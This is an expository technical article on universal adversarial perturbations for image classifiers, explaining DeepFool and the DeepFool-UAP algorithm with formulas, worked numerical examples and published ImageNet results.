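# Universal adversarial perturbations computed from training images: DeepFool-UAP, SPGD, SGA, GAP and NAG

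## What a universal perturbation is and how it is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that, when added to almost any photograph, changes the label an image classifier gives it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the best image classifiers of the time and gave an algorithm for computing one from a set of sample images. Researchers already knew how to mislead a classifier with a change tailored to a single photograph. A universal perturbation is more convenient for an attacker, who can compute it once and then add it to any photograph, because it works on most photographs, including ones not used to compute it.

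### Images, scores and labels

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. In a fixed order, these values form a vector x, which is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation δ is a vector of the same length, and adding it to an image means adding the corresponding values.

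The classifier is a neural network with fixed weights. It turns x into one score per class, and the predicted label, written k̂(x), is the class with the highest score. A further step, the softmax, turns the scores f₁, f₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$q_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}}$$

For three classes with scores of 4, 3 and 1, the softmax gives about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Papers call these numbers probabilities, but a label given 70% is not necessarily right 70% of the time. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted label.

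The decision boundary between two classes, such as "whale" and "turtle", is the set of points where their scores tie for the highest. If the scores were linear in the pixel values, this boundary would be a flat hyperplane, and the shortest path from an image to it would be perpendicular to it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its method for single images on this fact. The boundary is curved in a real network, so the method treats it as flat for one short step at a time.

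To know which way to push an image, an attacker computes a gradient with respect to the input. This is a list of slopes, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which some output of the network rises as that value increases. Training a network uses gradients too, but training moves the weights and leaves the images alone, while an attack leaves the weights alone and moves the image. The output in question may be a class score, or a loss: a number that grows as the probability of a given label shrinks. The commonest loss, cross-entropy, is −log q for that label. For a small δ,

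$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

and the product on the right explains how faint changes add up. Suppose every slope had size 0.0001. Moving one pixel value by 10 levels would shift the score by 0.001. Moving all 150,528 values by 10 levels, each in the direction that raises the score, would shift it by about 150. Real networks are not linear over such a distance, so the sum shows only the mechanism.

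### One image or most images

*DeepFool* searches for the smallest change that alters the label of one image. On ImageNet photographs, the changes it found, measured as vectors, averaged 0.27% of the image's length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. Each new image needs its own computation, with full access to the network. A universal perturbation can be applied to new images without further computation, but it has to be larger. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) observe that a change of at most 2 levels per pixel value, tailored to one image, is often enough to considerably degrade an ordinary ImageNet classifier's performance, whereas earlier work on universal perturbations allowed changes of up to 10 levels.

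Five methods of computing a universal perturbation δ from sample images matter most here. DeepFool-UAP, the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (also called iDeepFool or simply UAP), goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the current δ fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would take that image across a boundary. Shafahi and colleagues use stochastic projected gradient ascent (SPGD), which changes δ in the direction that raises the average loss over a small batch of images. Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), which Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, adds up the gradients of many small batches before each change to δ. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained a second network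 to turn one fixed pattern of noise into δ. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG* (network for adversary generation), trained a network to turn random vectors into many different δ.

### The definition and the budget

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation v by two conditions, where x is an image from the distribution μ of natural images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

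The perturbation may be no larger than ξ, and it must change the predicted label with probability at least 1 − δ. In this formula δ is a tolerance, the share of images on which the perturbation may fail, so with δ = 0.2 it must work on at least 80% of them. Most later papers write δ for the perturbation itself, and Shafahi and colleagues use ξ for the tolerance. From here on, δ is the perturbation and ε is its budget, the largest size it may have.

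Neither condition involves the true content of the image. Any pattern within the budget qualifies if it changes enough labels, even if a smaller pattern would also work.

The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure size, commonly ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set budgets of 2,000 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. The average ImageNet validation image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250, so each budget is about 4% of the corresponding image norm. That is roughly fifteen to twenty times the relative length of *DeepFool*'s changes for single images. The ℓ∞ budget of 10 has since become the usual one, written as 10/255 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

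The two budgets allow different perturbations, so we can infer little from a result under one norm about the result under the other. A pattern that changes all 150,528 values by exactly 10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 2,000 allows a few very large changes in one corner of the picture, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe patterns of this size as "quasi-imperceptible". They support this with example pictures rather than a test with viewers, so the budget is best read as a convention that makes papers comparable.

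If an update pushes δ over budget, projection replaces it with the nearest pattern that the budget allows. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to the range from −ε to ε. With a budget of 10, the three-pixel pattern (14, −3, −22) becomes (10, −3, −10). For ℓ2, projection shrinks the whole pattern by one factor, which preserves its direction, unlike clipping. The same pattern has an ℓ2 length of 26.2, so a budget of 10 turns it into about (5.3, −1.1, −8.4).

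Poursaeed and colleagues also clip the perturbed image to the valid pixel range before it enters the classifier, in addition to enforcing the budget. For example, a pixel value of 250 plus a perturbation of 10 would be 260, which is above the maximum of 255, so it is clipped to 255. The effective change in very bright or very dark areas can therefore be smaller than δ.

### Counting the labels that change

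The standard measure of success is the fooling ratio, or fooling rate: the share of images whose predicted label changes when someone adds δ. Over N test images,

$$\text{fooling ratio} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \hat k(x_i+\delta)\neq \hat k(x_i)\,\}$$

It compares the classifier with itself, and it takes no account of whether the original label was right. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of images with the correct label. The two come apart on any classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels seven out of ten images correctly, and δ then has these effects:

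| Label before | Label after | Images | Counts as fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 5 | yes |
| right | right | 2 | no |
| wrong | right | 1 | yes |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 1 | yes |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 1 | no |

Seven labels change, so the fooling ratio is 70%. Accuracy falls 40 points, from 70% to 30%. The fooling ratio is never smaller than the fall in accuracy. An image that goes from one wrong label to another raises the fooling ratio but doesn't change accuracy, and an image that goes from wrong to right raises both.

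Shafahi and colleagues object to this last case because the fooling ratio counts correcting the classifier's mistake as a success for the attacker. They report accuracy under attack instead. They also call the fooling ratio an uncommon metric, but they were mistaken, at least within this field. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, call it the most widely adopted measure, and papers from 2023 and 2025 still report it.

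The objection is sound in substance. Poursaeed and colleagues anticipate it, arguing that the two measures are highly correlated because the classifiers are accurate to begin with. Their figures for perturbations tailored to each image allow a rough check. On the network VGG-16 with a budget of 10, the fooling ratio was 80.8% and the remaining accuracy 17.7%. Shafahi and colleagues give the accuracy of an undisturbed VGG-16 as 70.9%. If the two groups' copies of the network were about equally good, accuracy fell by about 53 points, well short of 80.8. The measures may well rank attacks in the same order, but a reader who takes a fooling ratio for lost accuracy will overestimate the damage. The fooling ratio has the advantage of needing no correct labels, so anyone can compute it on any set of photographs.

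A stricter measure counts successes only among the images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. In the table above, that is five out of seven, or 71%. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a paper on attacks under another norm, uses this measure and points out a drawback. Rates for two networks may be computed on different images, because each network has its own set of correctly labelled images.

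### The usual test on ImageNet

Nearly all the published figures come from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with over 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images (*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, 2026). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each pattern from 10,000 training images, on average 10 per category, and measured the fooling ratio on all 50,000 validation images. Liu and colleagues and Mopuri and colleagues did the same, but with exactly 10 images per category. Shafahi and colleagues used 5,000 images for their main comparison.

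"Training images" here means X, the set of images from which an attacker computes δ, rather than the images used to train the classifier. In the usual test, X is a sample of less than 1% of the classifier's set. The test uses validation images, which belong to neither set, because a pattern that changed labels only on the images in X would not be universal.

Unless a paper says otherwise, the figures are also for non-targeted attacks, where any change of label counts as a success. A targeted attack must produce a specific label the attacker chose in advance.

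### What the attacker must have

All five methods need a network's weights to compute gradients. Testing δ on that same network gives a white-box fooling ratio. Transfer is the effect of δ on another network, whose weights the attacker may never have seen; papers call this the black-box setting. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measures transfer by comparing the second network's labels with and without δ, so a disagreement between the two networks about the clean image does not count as success. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed 77.8% of labels on that network and 53.6% on GoogLeNet.

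The attacker also needs images and, for some methods, correct labels. DeepFool-UAP, SGA and NAG use the label that the classifier predicts for the clean image and try to move the prediction away from it. Poursaeed and colleagues offer two losses for GAP. One uses the true label, while the other doesn't need it because it targets the class that the network rates least likely. SPGD maximises the network's training loss, which ordinarily depends on the true label.

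Data-dependent methods compute δ with sample images from the domain that the classifier was built for, while data-free methods use no such images. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) calls them "data-driven" and "data-independent". *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) classes all five methods as data-dependent. It also says that such methods rely on labels, which is too strong for the three that use the classifier's own predictions instead. The earliest data-free method, *Fast Feature Fool* (2017), looks for a pattern that increases the activity in every layer of the network.

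Zhang and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that an attacker has the original training set, and Lee and colleagues say that access to data from the target domain is often impractical. This objection is fair for a classifier that a company trained on private pictures, but weaker for ImageNet classifiers, since ImageNet is open to researchers. An attacker can also use photographs from another collection. Zhang and colleagues classify one such method, which uses images from the COCO collection, as data-free, so "data-free" in a table of results does not always mean that the attacker had no photographs.

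## DeepFool: the smallest change that alters one image's label

DeepFool-UAP adds up the changes that DeepFool computes for single images. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the ideal change r for an image x as the shortest one that alters the predicted label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat k(x+r)\neq \hat k(x)$$

A single formula gives this change exactly for a linear classifier. DeepFool approximates it for a neural network by applying the formula several times. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that r can be used to attack the image, and that its length measures the classifier's robustness around that image.

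### A flat boundary between two classes

A linear classifier for two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b, and the sign of f(x) determines the label. The vector w has one weight per pixel value. The boundary between the classes is the hyperplane where f(x) = 0.

The shortest route to it is perpendicular, which here means in the direction of w. To see this, take any two points p and q on the boundary. Both w·p and w·q equal −b, so w·(p − q) = 0, and w is perpendicular to every line within the boundary. The change we want is therefore r = tw for some number t. Moving x by tw alters f by t‖w‖², and f has to reach zero, so f(x) + t‖w‖² = 0. This gives

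$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

The distance depends on the slope as well as the score. If f(x) is 10, the image is 10 units from the boundary when w has length 1 and 2 units away when w has length 5.

### The nearest of several boundaries

With more than two classes, each class k has its own score, f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Let c be the current label. The gap f_k(x) − f_c(x) is negative as long as c has the higher score, and it is zero on the boundary between c and k. The slopes of this gap are w_k − w_c, so the distance to that boundary is

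$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x)-f_c(x)|}{\|w_k-w_c\|_2}$$

DeepFool computes d_k for every class except c, picks the class with the smallest distance, and moves x straight to the boundary with that class. For a linear classifier, this is the smallest possible change, because the region classified as c is a polyhedron with the boundaries as its faces, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face.

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, and starts at (0, 0) with class 1 as its label. The other two classes compare as follows:

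| | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to class 1 | −1 + 0.6a + 0.8b | −1.5 + 3a |
| Gap at (0, 0) | −1 | −1.5 |
| Length of the slope vector | 1 | 3 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortest change that reaches it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, 0) |

Class 2 has the smaller score gap, but class 3 has the nearer boundary because its gap closes three times as fast. DeepFool's step is therefore r = (1.5/9) × (3, 0) = (0.5, 0).

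At (0.5, 0) classes 1 and 3 tie exactly, so the image has reached the boundary without crossing it. DeepFool multiplies the change by 1.02, which takes the image to (0.51, 0). The gap for class 3 is now +0.03, while the gap for class 2 is still −0.694, so the new label is class 3.

### Repeating the step on a neural network

On a network, DeepFool uses the gradients at the current point to build a linear classifier, solves the problem for that classifier, moves, and then builds a new one at the point it has reached:

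1. At the current point, which is at first the image itself, compute the score of each class and its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
2. Compute the distance to each boundary with the formula above, using differences between gradients in place of w_k − w_c.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the network still gives the original label, go back to step 1.
5. Once the label has changed, add up all the moves and multiply the sum by 1.02.

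The nearest class can change between rounds. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool typically needed fewer than three rounds. The multiplication in step 5 also matters for networks, because the moves often converge to a point on the boundary itself.

For two classes, the procedure is a version of Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero, adapted to functions of many variables. The formula sets the length of each step, so the user doesn't have to tune a step size.

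### The step under the ℓ∞ norm

The ℓ∞ norm calls for a different step. Suppose no pixel value may move by more than t. The gap then rises fastest if every value moves by exactly t, up or down according to the sign of its slope, and the total rise is t times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of the slope vector. Writing w′ for the slopes of the gap and f′ for its value, the distance to a boundary is |f′|/‖w′‖₁, and the step to the nearest one is

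$$r = \frac{|f'|}{\|w'\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w')$$

In the three-class example, the ℓ∞ distance to class 2 is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and the change that reaches it is (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Its largest entry is smaller, but its ℓ2 length is slightly greater. Class 3 is still nearer, at 0.5. On a photograph, the ℓ2 step puts most of the change where the slopes are steep, while the ℓ∞ step changes every value with a nonzero slope by the same amount.

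### Why the result can be longer than the minimum

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and do not claim that it is guaranteed to find the smallest change for a network. Each round takes the shortest step from the current point, without checking whether a different route from the original image would have been shorter.

A small example with a curved boundary shows how DeepFool can miss the smallest change. Take two classes with f(a, b) = −1 + a + 3ab, and start at (0, 0), where f is −1. The slopes there are 1 for a and 0 for b, so DeepFool moves to (1, 0), where f is zero. That change has length 1 before the final multiplication. But f is also zero at about (0.49, 0.35), only 0.60 from the start. DeepFool misses this closer point because raising b increases f only when a is positive, so the gradient at (0, 0) doesn't show the effect.

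The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so one test of DeepFool's result is the angle between its change and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, the slopes at (1, 0) are 1 and 3, so the change (1, 0) is about 72 degrees from the perpendicular. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the two directions align, on three networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The average was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a WideResNet. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to about 82 degrees, so the changes on ResNet-18 were almost parallel to the boundary.

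They also found that DeepFool's changes are larger than necessary. When they gradually shrank the changes on ResNet-18, the share of fooled images fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length. The 2% that DeepFool deliberately adds accounts for a small part of that excess. DeepFool stops at the first point it reaches with a new label, which may lie well past the boundary.

Their remedy, SuperDeepFool, first runs DeepFool until it finds a point with a new label. It then keeps only the part of the change perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and runs DeepFool again from the result. In the curved example, keeping only that part shortens the change from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0.3). One more DeepFool step brings it to about (0.52, 0.37), which crosses the boundary with a length of 0.63, close to the minimum of 0.60.

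### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they divided the length of the change by the length of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test images. They mainly compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, changing every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the training loss.

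| Network | DeepFool: relative size | Sign method: relative size | DeepFool: time per image | Sign method: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
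| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

The ImageNet times were measured on a GTX 750 Ti, a consumer graphics card, and the other times on a 2015 laptop without GPU support. On the two ImageNet networks, DeepFool's changes were about one thirteenth and one twenty-fifth the size of the sign method's, and took about ten times as long to compute.

These ratios overstate DeepFool's advantage. The sign method used one ε for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, so an image close to a boundary received as large a change as one far from it. DeepFool fits the length to each image. The comparison also measures ℓ2 length, but the sign method changes every value equally, a step designed for ℓ∞. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool on the four smaller networks and measured both methods in ℓ∞, the sign method's changes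 were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in ℓ2. There are no ℓ∞ figures for ImageNet.

DeepFool's advantage over an older attack, which solves a series of optimisation problems for each image, was mostly speed. On Network in Network, the older attack produced changes of 0.024, against DeepFool's 0.023, but took more than 50 seconds per image.

The size of the changes also mattered when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used them to make networks more robust. They trained each of the four smaller networks for five more passes over perturbed images. With DeepFool's changes, the robustness of Network in Network rose by about 40% and its test error fell from 11.5% to 11.2%. Training with the sign method's changes instead raised the error to 21.2%. They suspected that these changes were too large, and found that doubling or tripling DeepFool's changes also made a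 network less robust. They measured robustness with DeepFool, which may favour networks trained on its output.

### How close later attacks came to the minimum

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why the smallest change that alters an image's label is harder to find than a damaging change within a fixed size limit. Projection easily keeps a change within the limit, but no simple projection ensures that the label changes. Many attacks therefore minimise a weighted sum of the change's length and a misclassification term, and must search for a suitable weight for each image. On MNIST, the best weight ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

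Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran that search despite the computation it takes and found much smaller changes than DeepFool. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, their changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.32 on the ImageNet network Inception v3, compared with 0.91 for their own implementation of DeepFool. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.17 for their attack and 0.85 for DeepFool. They reported that their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to run it on 1,000 ImageNet images.

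Later attacks came much closer to DeepFool's speed. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that DeepFool's perturbations had a median length of 0.31 and took an average of 23 gradient computations per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.21 with more than 80,000 computations, and SuperDeepFool reached 0.09 with 37. Three other attacks reached 0.10 with between 100 and 1,000 computations.

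On the scale of 0 to 255, a length of 0.31 is about 79 and a length of 0.09 is about 23. The ℓ2 budget of 2,000 for universal perturbations is 25 times DeepFool's 79 but 87 times the smaller length of 23. Fooling most images with one pattern therefore takes an even larger perturbation, relative to fooling a single image, than DeepFool's measurements suggest.

SuperDeepFool's inventors had an interest in showing DeepFool's weaknesses, but an independent test also found weaknesses. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. An attack scores 100% if, on every image, it matches the smallest change found by any of the attacks. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the original DeepFool code scored 67.2% and the best attacks 98.9%. Averaged over five networks, four of them with defences, the best DeepFool implementation scored 40.6% in ℓ2, and Cinà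 and colleagues list it among the worst performers. One defence, which makes gradients uninformative, lowers that average. DeepFool scored about 1% against it and averaged about 50% over the other four networks.

DeepFool's results also depend on the implementation. On the undefended network, the version in one widely used software library scored 47.9% and changed the label of fewer images than the original code, despite using far more computation. The original code used an average of 4 forward passes, which compute scores, and 24 backward passes, which compute gradients. The best attacks used roughly 500 to 1,000 of each.

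## Adding up DeepFool steps over many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned DeepFool into a method for universal perturbations by keeping a running total of its changes over many images.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm needs a set of images X, a network, a budget ε and a target fooling ratio, such as 80%.

1. Set δ to zero.
2. Take an image x from X and compare the network's label for x + δ with its label for x. If they differ, δ already fools this image, so go on to the next one.
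3. If the labels are the same, run DeepFool from x + δ to find a change r that gives the image a new label.
4. Add r to δ, and project the sum back into the budget if it is too large.
5. After the last image, compute the fooling ratio of δ on all of X. Stop if it has reached the target. Otherwise make another pass, starting from the current δ.

In symbols, with P for the projection, steps 3 and 4 are

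$$r = \arg\min_{r'} \|r'\|_2 \ \text{ subject to }\ \hat k(x+\delta+r')\neq \hat k(x), \qquad \delta \leftarrow P(\delta + r)$$

DeepFool starts from x + δ rather than from x, so r covers only the remaining distance to a decision boundary. An image that δ has already moved most of the way there adds little to the total.

Shafahi and colleagues reprint the algorithm with the test in step 2 reversed, evidently by mistake. In that version the pattern would stay at zero, because a pattern of zeros changes no labels and the algorithm would therefore skip every image.

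A pass over 10,000 images can require 10,000 runs of DeepFool. In timings from *Fast Feature Fool*, the original code took 3,507 seconds for VGG-F, 3,947 for CaffeNet and 13,781 for GoogLeNet, or about one to four hours. To save time, the code checks only a limited number of class boundaries for each image, so r may not lead to the nearest one. Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, re-ran the algorithm and found it infeasible to check all 1,000 classes. Checking more classes generally gave higher fooling ratios.

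### A two-pixel example

Suppose each image has only two pixel values, so δ = (δ₁, δ₂), and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.8. X contains three images, and the table shows the first pass. To keep the numbers simple, an image counts as fooled as soon as it reaches the boundary, without DeepFool's extra 2%.

| Image | Gets a new label when | Change added | δ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | δ₁ reaches 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
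| B | δ₂ reaches 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| C | δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 1.8 | (0.35, 0.35) | (0.95, 0.85), clipped to (0.8, 0.8) |

For image C, the sum δ₁ + δ₂ is 1.1 and has to rise by 0.7. The shortest step that does this adds 0.35 to each value. Both values then exceed the budget, and clipping them reduces the sum to 1.6, which is too small to fool C. The budget allows no larger sum, so no pattern within it can fool C.

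The pass ends with A and B fooled, a fooling ratio of 67%. If the target was 60%, the algorithm stops here. If it was 80%, the next pass and every later one skip A and B, add (0.1, 0.1) for C, and clip δ back to (0.8, 0.8).

A fourth image, D, gets a new label when δ₁ falls to −0.3. After the step for C, δ is (0.8, 0.8), so DeepFool's change for D is (−1.1, 0) and δ becomes (−0.3, 0.8). D is now fooled, but A no longer is, because it needs δ₁ to be at least 0.6. In the second pass, A's step takes δ to (0.6, 0.8), C's step takes it back to (0.8, 0.8) after clipping, and D's step returns it to (−0.3, 0.8). The passes repeat this cycle, each ending with B and D fooled, a ratio of 50%.

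### Why the loop need not end

In that example, no pattern could have done better than 50%, because A and D need opposite changes and no allowed pattern fools C. But the loop can also run forever when a good pattern exists. Suppose X consists of three images like A, followed by B and D. The pattern (0.6, 0.5) fools four of the five. The algorithm reaches this pattern after B, but then D's step takes δ to (−0.3, 0.5), which fools only B and D. Because the algorithm computes the fooling ratio only at the end of each pass, with a target of 75% it would find 40% and start again every time, despite having reached a successful pattern during the pass.

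Shuffling X before each pass would solve this problem. A pass then ends at (0.6, 0.5) unless D comes after all three images like A, which happens one time in four. Kühne and Tödtli shuffle the images between passes, as do Dai and Shu (2019) in *Fast-UAP*. Keeping the best pattern found so far would also help, but the published algorithm returns the last one.

The example exaggerates how much damage one image can do, because D's step is about as long as the whole pattern. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's change for a single photograph has an average length of roughly 95, compared with about 3,880 for a pattern that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 10. A single step therefore makes little difference to a pattern built over thousands of images, although many steps together can still undo earlier progress.

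Shafahi and colleagues point out that the outer loop is "not guaranteed to converge". When Dai and Shu ran the original algorithm with 10,000 images, the fooling ratio stopped rising before it reached 80% on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNeXt-101, and they ended each run at that point. Kühne and Tödtli instead stopped after 20 passes.

Waris Radji (2022), a student who repeated the experiment on a small scale, also set a target of 80% but reached only 56%. He used 1,000 images, an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 and a VGG-11 network adapted to 20 classes. Radji attributes the shortfall to the small number of images. This explanation is doubtful if the 56% was measured on X itself, because with a smaller X, δ has to fool fewer images and the target should be easier to reach.

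### What the steps leave out

DeepFool-UAP aims for a high fooling ratio but uses that ratio only to decide when to stop. It computes each r for one image, without accounting for how adding r to δ affects the other images in X. The ratio rises only if the change happens to fool more new images than it stops δ from fooling, so the method depends on different images needing similar changes.

The algorithm also doesn't ensure that δ keeps fooling the images it already fools. A later image's step can undo the effect on an earlier one, as D's step shows, and Kühne and Tödtli note that projection can too. If an image needed δ₁ + δ₂ to reach 1.7, the unclipped pattern (0.95, 0.85) would fool it but the clipped pattern (0.8, 0.8) would not. The algorithm detects the loss only when it reaches that image again in the next pass.

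The norms can also differ, because the formula for r minimises ℓ2 length even when the budget is in ℓ∞. Suppose an image gets a new label when 3δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 2.8, and the budget is again 0.8. Starting from zero, the shortest ℓ2 change is (0.84, 0.28). Clipping turns it into (0.8, 0.28), which gives a sum of only 2.68, so the image keeps its label. The change (0.7, 0.7) is within the budget and would change the label, and the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool finds it in one step. If the algorithm repeats the ℓ2 step, clipping removes the increase in δ₁ each time, and the small increase in δ₂ closes only a tenth of the remaining gap.

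The direction of each step also affects how fast the pattern grows. For a current pattern δ and a new change r,

$$\|\delta+r\|_2^2 = \|\delta\|_2^2 + \|r\|_2^2 + 2\,\|\delta\|_2\,\|r\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between them. If every change had a length of 95 and pointed the same way, 21 of them would fill an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. If each were at right angles to the pattern so far, it would take about 440. A change that points against the pattern can make it shorter. In the example with four images, D's step reduces the length of δ from 1.13 to 0.85.

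Dai and Shu built their variant, Fast-UAP, on this observation. Among the changes that would fool the current image, it looks for the one closest in direction to δ, even if a shorter one exists. It took about 1,500 seconds to reach a fooling ratio of 60% on DenseNet-121, compared with 5,100 for the original algorithm. Its final white-box fooling ratios on seven networks were 3.1 to 9.1 percentage points higher than the original's, and 6.6 points higher on average.

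Their geometric argument explains the speed better than it explains the higher final ratios. Both methods had the same ℓ∞ budget and ran until they stopped improving, so faster growth alone should not have changed the final ratios. Dai and Shu leave this question to future work. Their results do show that the shortest change for each image isn't the best one to add.

### White-box results on ImageNet

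Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the algorithm on six networks. The table gives the white-box fooling ratios for an ℓ∞ budget of 10, along with those from two re-runs by other researchers, who used the same numbers of training and validation images.

| Network | Original: images in X | Original: validation | Kühne and Tödtli: validation | Dai and Shu: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | – | – |
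| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 90% | – |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 59% | 77.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 54% | 76.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 73% | – |

In the original experiment, the patterns worked almost as well on new images as on the 10,000 images in X. The largest difference was 1.9 points, on GoogLeNet, and on CaffeNet the validation ratio was slightly higher than the ratio on X. These small differences show that the patterns hardly fitted peculiarities of X, at least when tested on new photographs from the same collection. With 150,528 adjustable values, each pattern could in principle have done so. Smaller sets of images gave lower validation ratios.

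With an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, the validation ratios ranged from 82.0% on GoogLeNet to 90.3% on VGG-16, and again stayed close to those on X. CaffeNet and VGG-F were the easiest to fool under the ℓ∞ budget, but VGG-16 and ResNet-152 were easier under the ℓ2 budget, so any comparison of these networks' robustness has to name the norm. Dai and Shu decided against ℓ2 for their own experiments because their ℓ2 patterns often caused noticeable colour shifts.

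The re-runs confirm that the method works, but they do not consistently reproduce the original fooling ratios. On VGG-19, Kühne and Tödtli's ratio was 24 points below the original, while Dai and Shu's was within two points of it. Stopping too early probably does not explain the gap, since Kühne and Tödtli report that their ratios had levelled off by the twentieth pass. They had to reconstruct several settings that the original paper documented poorly, and they used publicly available weights because the paper did not specify its own. They suspect that the settings they adopted from the paper may suit GoogLeNet best, the only network on which they exceeded the original result.

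Another possible cause, which they do not discuss, is that their written procedure scales down the whole pattern when δ grows too large, instead of clipping individual values. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8, scaling turns (0.95, 0.85) into (0.8, 0.72), whereas clipping gives (0.8, 0.8). If their code did the same, one large value would have weakened every other part of the pattern.

These differences are large enough that a comparison between DeepFool-UAP and a newer method depends on which DeepFool-UAP run is the baseline. On VGG-16, a new method with a fooling ratio of 75% would score 16 points above Kühne and Tödtli's run and three points below the original.

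### A different order gives a different pattern

The result depends on the order of the images. In the four-image example, a pass in the order A, B, C, D ends at (−0.3, 0.8), while a pass in the order D, A, B, C ends at (0.8, 0.8). Each pattern fools two of the four images, but their directions are about 65 degrees apart.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the same effect on GoogLeNet. They shuffled X in five different ways and obtained five different patterns. The normalised inner product of any two patterns, which is the cosine of the angle between them, was at most 0.1, so the angles were at least about 84 degrees. A network therefore has many universal perturbations.

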